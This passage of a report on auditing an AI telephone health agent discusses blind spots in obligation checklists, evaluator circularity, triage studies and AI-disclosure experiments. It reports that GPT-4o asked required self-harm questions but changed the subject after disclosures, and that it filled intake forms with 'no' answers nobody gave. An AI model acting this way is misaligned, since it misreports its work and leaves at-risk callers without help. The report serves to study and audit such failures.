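An operator can look for this blind spot by deliberately deleting an obligation from the file. If someone removes the red-flag questions and rebuilds the instructions and tests, neither will mention those questions, so every test will pass. A separate set of tests, written from the clinical protocol by someone who hasn't seen the file, would fail. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues included a limited check of this kind. In 5 of their 43 test calls, the scenario itself named tools that the agent must not use, but neither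 version of the agent used any of them. Their file checker also rejects broken references, but it only warns about an approved sentence that no state uses, which could be a mandatory disclosure that somebody forgot to connect.

Fox and colleagues had a related problem, because their most elaborate judge lists facts from a transcript in much the same way that they built their answer key. They ran several checks to rule out a circular result. A cruder method with its own prompts reached similar ranking scores. Their fact-extraction step recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down in advance. A physician also reviewed ten cases where the elaborate judge and a simpler one disagreed, without knowing which judge had given which answer, and sided with the elaborate one every time. But the physician was one of the paper's authors, and an outside reviewer would have been more convincing.

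Asking a model whether the list of obligations is complete is unlikely to help much. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed sets of acceptable answers with two members missing. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters found them only 10% to 15% of the time, although they readily suggested additions to sets that were already complete. A stronger model suggested more additions, but its rate of detecting omissions was still indistinguishable from its false-alarm rate. A lawyer or clinician should instead go through the official text clause by clause and mark which obligation on the list covers each clause.

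### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor of the health line could ask for the following:

- **The obligations**, with the official text beside each one, the name of the person who approved the interpretation, and the tests that someone wrote without using the agent's file.
- **The judge's errors** for each obligation, as counts of omissions caught and missed and of complete calls cleared and flagged, with real and planted omissions kept apart.
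- **The raw and corrected omission rates**, with an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge.
- **The number of calls and of triggers** behind each rate, how the operator chose the calls, and which ones were simulated.
- **A dated list of changes** to the model, prompt, detector and judge, showing which results belong to the version now taking calls.
- **The recordings**, including those of calls that passed.

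The auditor should listen to a random sample of the passed calls without seeing the judge's answers. Fifty calls are manageable, and if none of them lacks a required item, the share of wrongly passed calls is probably below 6%. This limit is weak, but it doesn't depend on the operator's judge. The auditor should score the calls against the law and the clinical protocol, because scoring them against the operator's file would repeat any mistake in it.

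## Items that are covered in form but not in substance

An agent can ask a required question, get a worrying answer and go straight to the next item. If the agent is only obliged to ask the question, an auditor has to pass the conversation. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot at Johns Hopkins University in which a model moved on in this way in most of its interviews.

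### A disclosure followed by a change of subject

Psychiatric intake is a clinician's first structured conversation with a patient. The pilot used simulated patients, adapted from those Ivey and colleagues built for research interviews. Each patient had ten yes-or-no facts for the interviewer to find, such as current alcohol use or earlier psychiatric treatment, and one safety concern, such as a high risk of self-harm. The patients mentioned self-harm only if the interviewer asked directly and carefully. Six clinicians each interviewed one of two patients by text for about 20 minutes, and GPT-4o interviewed each patient five times.

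| Measure | Clinicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with the answer "yes" that the interviewer found | 7 of 18 (38.9%) | 22 of 25 (88.0%) |
| Safety concern identified | 3 of 6 | 9 of 10 |
| Identified concerns with enough detail | 2 of 3 | 3 of 9 |

The transcripts show that GPT-4o rarely followed up on current risk, although the first two rows make it look like the better interviewer. In one of the ten interviews, it asked no safety question. In the other nine, the patient disclosed something, and GPT-4o changed the subject in seven of them, six times without acknowledging the disclosure and once after a brief acknowledgment. In one of the remaining two, it asked about past episodes instead of the current risk, and in the other it asked whether the patient had the means to harm themselves. The ten interviews would therefore score 90% on an obligation to ask about safety, and 10% on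 one that also required a follow-up about current risk.

In the published example, the patient answers the question about self-harm with "not really", then adds that they get tired of everything sometimes but aren't going to do anything. GPT-4o then asks about concentration. A clinician who got a similar answer stayed with the subject for six turns, asking about loss of pleasure, hopelessness, passive thoughts of suicide, and finally means of suicide. When the patient said it was hard to explain, the clinician asked again.

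The model also filled in answers that nobody had given. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o complete a form from each transcript. The forms for its own ten interviews contained 21 answers on topics that never came up, compared with five for the six clinician sessions. All of these answers were "no", and nearly all were correct, because "no" is the usual answer to those questions. A health line that completed its red-flag form this way would record correct answers for most callers but miss the few who do have red-flag symptoms.

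The numbers are too small to show that clinicians get more detail. If both groups were equally likely to get it, a gap this large in the clinicians' favor would occur about 36% of the time. The comparison of facts also puts the clinicians at a disadvantage, since their intakes at Johns Hopkins routinely last more than an hour. To match the two groups, the researchers gave GPT-4o as many messages as the clinicians had sent on average, 26 for one patient and 29 for the other. With a fixed number of messages, each follow-up about self-harm takes the place of a question about something else, so the model's coverage is broad partly because it skipped follow-ups.

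GPT-4o is also a 2024 model. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on medical questions that doctors had checked. Of 25 questions about suicide and self-harm, GPT-4o answered one correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 12. The researchers had picked questions that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong, so the scores don't show how often either model fails in general, but they suggest that a repeat of the pilot with a current model would go better.

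### Reaching the topic without getting the fact

An interviewer can also cover a topic and learn nothing from it. In *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery*, Gui, Zandi and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of choosing from 655 intake questions written by clinicians. Each simulated interview allowed 20 questions to find ten yes-or-no facts. One method chose at random, another followed a fixed clinical order, and the third had GPT-4o choose from up to 40 random candidates, using the conversation so far and a list of the facts still missing.

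| Method | Recorded answers that were correct | Facts with a recorded answer | Facts correct, guarded and terse patients | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.4% | 52.4% | 26.5% | 645 |
| Fixed order | 99.2% | 85.5% | 59.5% | 490 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | 99.4% | 96.0% | 89.0% | 590 |

The first column hardly varies between methods. Once a fact was in the transcript, the judge almost always read it correctly, so the methods differed in what they got patients to say. An operator who checks only the accuracy of completed fields would see almost no difference between the best and worst methods.

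Guarded patients tend to deflect a first question and answer a second. The fixed form asked only once per topic, while GPT-4o could return to a topic with a different question. GPT-4o also had the list of missing facts, which the fixed form didn't use. The result therefore supports keeping a list of open items at least as much as it supports letting a model choose the questions. The study used only four patient profiles, all played by models from the GPT-4o family.

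Asking before advising doesn't solve the problem either if the agent asks the wrong questions. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that sound harmless at first. In one, a patient who is vomiting suspects food poisoning but has diabetes and has skipped an insulin dose. Without special instructions, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 runs. A short instruction to ask first reduced this to 0 of 12.

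With the instruction, every run met the health line's order rule. But in a second test, where a simulated patient revealed only what the model asked about, diabetes came up in one of three vomiting runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. Three runs are too few to show that the instruction made things worse, but they do show that an agent can ask several sensible questions in the right order and still miss the one that matters. The remedy is for clinicians to add a question about long-term conditions and regular medicines to the list.

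### Answers that don't affect the decision

A clear answer doesn't help if the agent ignores it. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The models read emergency-department conversations in stages and rated each patient's urgency from 1 to 5. In one test on 50 conversations, they could wait to read more before deciding. Agreement with the correct rating, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.295 for the best model, 0.280 for GPT-5.5 and 0.215 for Claude Opus 4.6. Three expert clinicians, who tended to wait longer, scored between 0.887 and 0.943.

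The models based their ratings mostly on the patient's opening complaint. Deleting the first four turns changed their agreement with the correct rating by up to 0.21, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. Yet the models could find the important facts in those later turns. When Srirag and colleagues asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list the red flags there, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 per conversation in the most urgent simulated cases. In the four open-weight models, the probability of the correct rating fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of two to six.

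The researchers turned off extended reasoning for the main tests, but turning it on helped only one small model, and only slightly. Most of the conversations were simulated, though the same pattern appeared in 50 that clinicians wrote.

On the health line, a caller might begin with "I've got a cold" and later say yes to the question about trouble breathing. An agent that behaved like these models would record the "yes" and still give advice about colds. Code should therefore make the emergency referral whenever the form contains a "yes", regardless of how the model assesses the call overall.

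### What people do with an AI disclosure

A disclosure needs no answer, so it is covered in substance only if people notice it, understand it and act differently. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label together with the chatbot's purpose and instructions, including an instruction to hide that purpose.

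| Disclosure | Average shift toward the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

In the second group, 97.8% of people remembered the label, but they learned little from it. In every group, 98% to 99% said they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. A telephone caller may learn more from a disclosure because, as *Disclosure By Design* (2026) points out, people may expect a human on the phone. The experiment used text, so it can't show whether callers do learn more.

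Studies of health advice also find small or inconsistent effects. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot replies about symptoms. Disclaimers such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. About 27% accepted a reply about chest pain that the researchers had labeled inaccurate. The study didn't vary the disclaimers independently of the other features, and it measured only what people said they would do.

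In *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, disclosing that an aftercare video was AI-generated had no significant effect on whether people intended to follow the instructions. However, people who were told this were less willing to return to the same dentist than people who had watched a real person. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* reports that naming AI as the author of a message, compared with naming no author, lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points on a five-point scale.

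So the health line should disclose that it is an AI because callers are entitled to know, but its operators shouldn't rely on the disclosure to protect callers from bad advice. The result for the third group suggests that people respond more to a fact relevant to their decision. For a health agent, that might be "I can't examine you, so I could miss something serious", although none of these studies tested such a sentence.

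The obligation can still include responding when a caller seems confused about who they are talking to. If a caller asks whether they are talking to a real person, or says "thank you, nurse", the agent should repeat that it is an AI and offer to transfer them to a human if one is available. An auditor would then score how the agent handled the misunderstanding as well as whether the opening recording played.

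### Reminders for people in distress

Repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human are more contentious, because some of the companion laws require them for people who may be lonely or unwell. In an opinion paper published in February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that the reminders may not work and could do harm. They reason that users who are attached to a chatbot already know what it is, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Many confide in it because it can't judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens attachment. Telling an isolated person that their only support isn't human may leave them lonelier and, in extreme cases, add to suicidal thoughts.

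The laws assume that people are less likely to grow dependent on a chatbot if they are reminded that it can't feel human emotion. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo say current evidence doesn't support this. But UW-Milwaukee reports that they accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and less harmful when the conversation is less emotional.

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) gives each side a little support. Before a 15-minute chat, people read a description of an AI companion as either a mindless program or a being with thoughts and feelings. The description made some difference to whether they thought they could feel in tune with the companion, but none to whether they thought it could inspire or improve them. Wording can therefore change part of how people see a chatbot. However, the participants were new to the companion and read only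 one description, so the experiment did not test how a reminder every three hours affects attached users.

The argument that these reminders can cause harm rests mostly on related research about attachment and loneliness. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo says more research should determine the best timing and wording. Operators can't skip a legally required reminder, but New York's law lets them choose the wording. In a conversation about loneliness, the reminder could include an offer to connect the user to a person, so that it doesn't just take away the support they thought they had. The health line mostly avoids this problem because it makes its disclosure once, at the start of a short call.

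### Writing the response into the obligation

The obligation record in its basic form requires the agent to ask the red-flag questions before it gives advice. A stronger version also covers what happens to each answer. For trouble breathing, it could look like this:

| Part | What the record requires | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The approved question plays in full | Code, from the audio log |
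| Obtain a usable answer | The caller gives a clear "yes" or "no" about their breathing now | A judge, quoting the caller |
| Follow up | A vague answer leads at once to a narrower question; a second vague answer sends the call to a nurse | Code, once the judge has marked the answer as vague |
| Act | A "yes" leads to the emergency referral; only a clear "no" lets the call continue | Code |

The third row is a response rule, like the one for referrals. In the same notation, it is G(vague → (¬other W follow_up)), so after a vague answer the agent may say nothing else until it has asked the follow-up question.

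The outcome then depends on what the judge marks as vague. The record should include examples of vague answers, including a qualified "no". "Not really", "no more than usual" and "no, but I'm worn out" would all lead to another question. Under this rule, the patient in the Johns Hopkins example would have been asked directly about suicidal thoughts instead of about concentration. The health line doesn't need to attempt the clinician's six turns, because a nurse takes over after the second vague answer.

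The follow-up should be easier to answer than the first question. Repeating "Do you have trouble breathing?" will probably get another vague answer, but "Is your breathing worse today than usual?" gives the caller something to compare with.

A pair of simulated calls can test the last row. The two callers say the same things until the breathing question, when one says no and the other says yes. If the agent does the same thing next in both calls, its question had no effect, even if the agent asked it well. A tester can repeat this for each danger sign, and should include opening complaints that sound trivial, such as a cold or a pulled muscle, because these are the most likely to mislead the agent.

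### The price in time and false alarms

Following up makes some calls longer. In tests by Gui and colleagues, interviews in which GPT-4o chose the questions ran about 100 words, or 20%, longer than those using the fixed form, though they included slightly fewer questions.

Suppose the line asks 1,000 callers five red-flag questions each. One answer in ten is vague, and one in five of those is still vague when the agent asks again. Ten callers have a real danger sign but describe it vaguely at first. When the agent asks again, seven say yes, two stay vague and one says no.

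| What the agent does with a vague answer | Extra questions | Calls sent to a nurse | Callers in danger who get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Asks again, then sends the call to a nurse | About 480 | 96 | 9 of 10 |
| Sends the call to a nurse at once | 0 | 410 | 10 of 10 |

If each extra question and its answer take ten seconds, asking again adds about five seconds to the average call. That delay is small, although it falls entirely on the 41% of callers who give a vague answer. The burden on the nurses is larger, because 96 calls at five minutes each take eight hours, and only two of those callers are in danger.

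The second question can also produce a mistaken "yes". If that happened in 5% of the other 470 or so follow-ups, about 24 callers would hear that they need emergency help when they don't, compared with the seven who do need it. Clinicians would have to decide whether callers who give a hesitant "yes, a bit" should go to a nurse first. They might accept the false alarms for chest pain but not for a symptom that is usually harmless.

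Letting the model judge urgency wouldn't avoid this trade-off. The models that Srirag and colleagues tested rated the most urgent patients too low and tended to rate minor cases too high. In tests by Hua and colleagues, one model used heart-attack language with a 60-year-old man before he had given the exact location or severity of his stomach pain.

For each question, the operator should therefore track what share of vague answers the agent followed up and what share of the resulting transfers and referrals were unnecessary. If the breathing question produces far more vague answers than the others, rewording it would save more time than loosening the rule.
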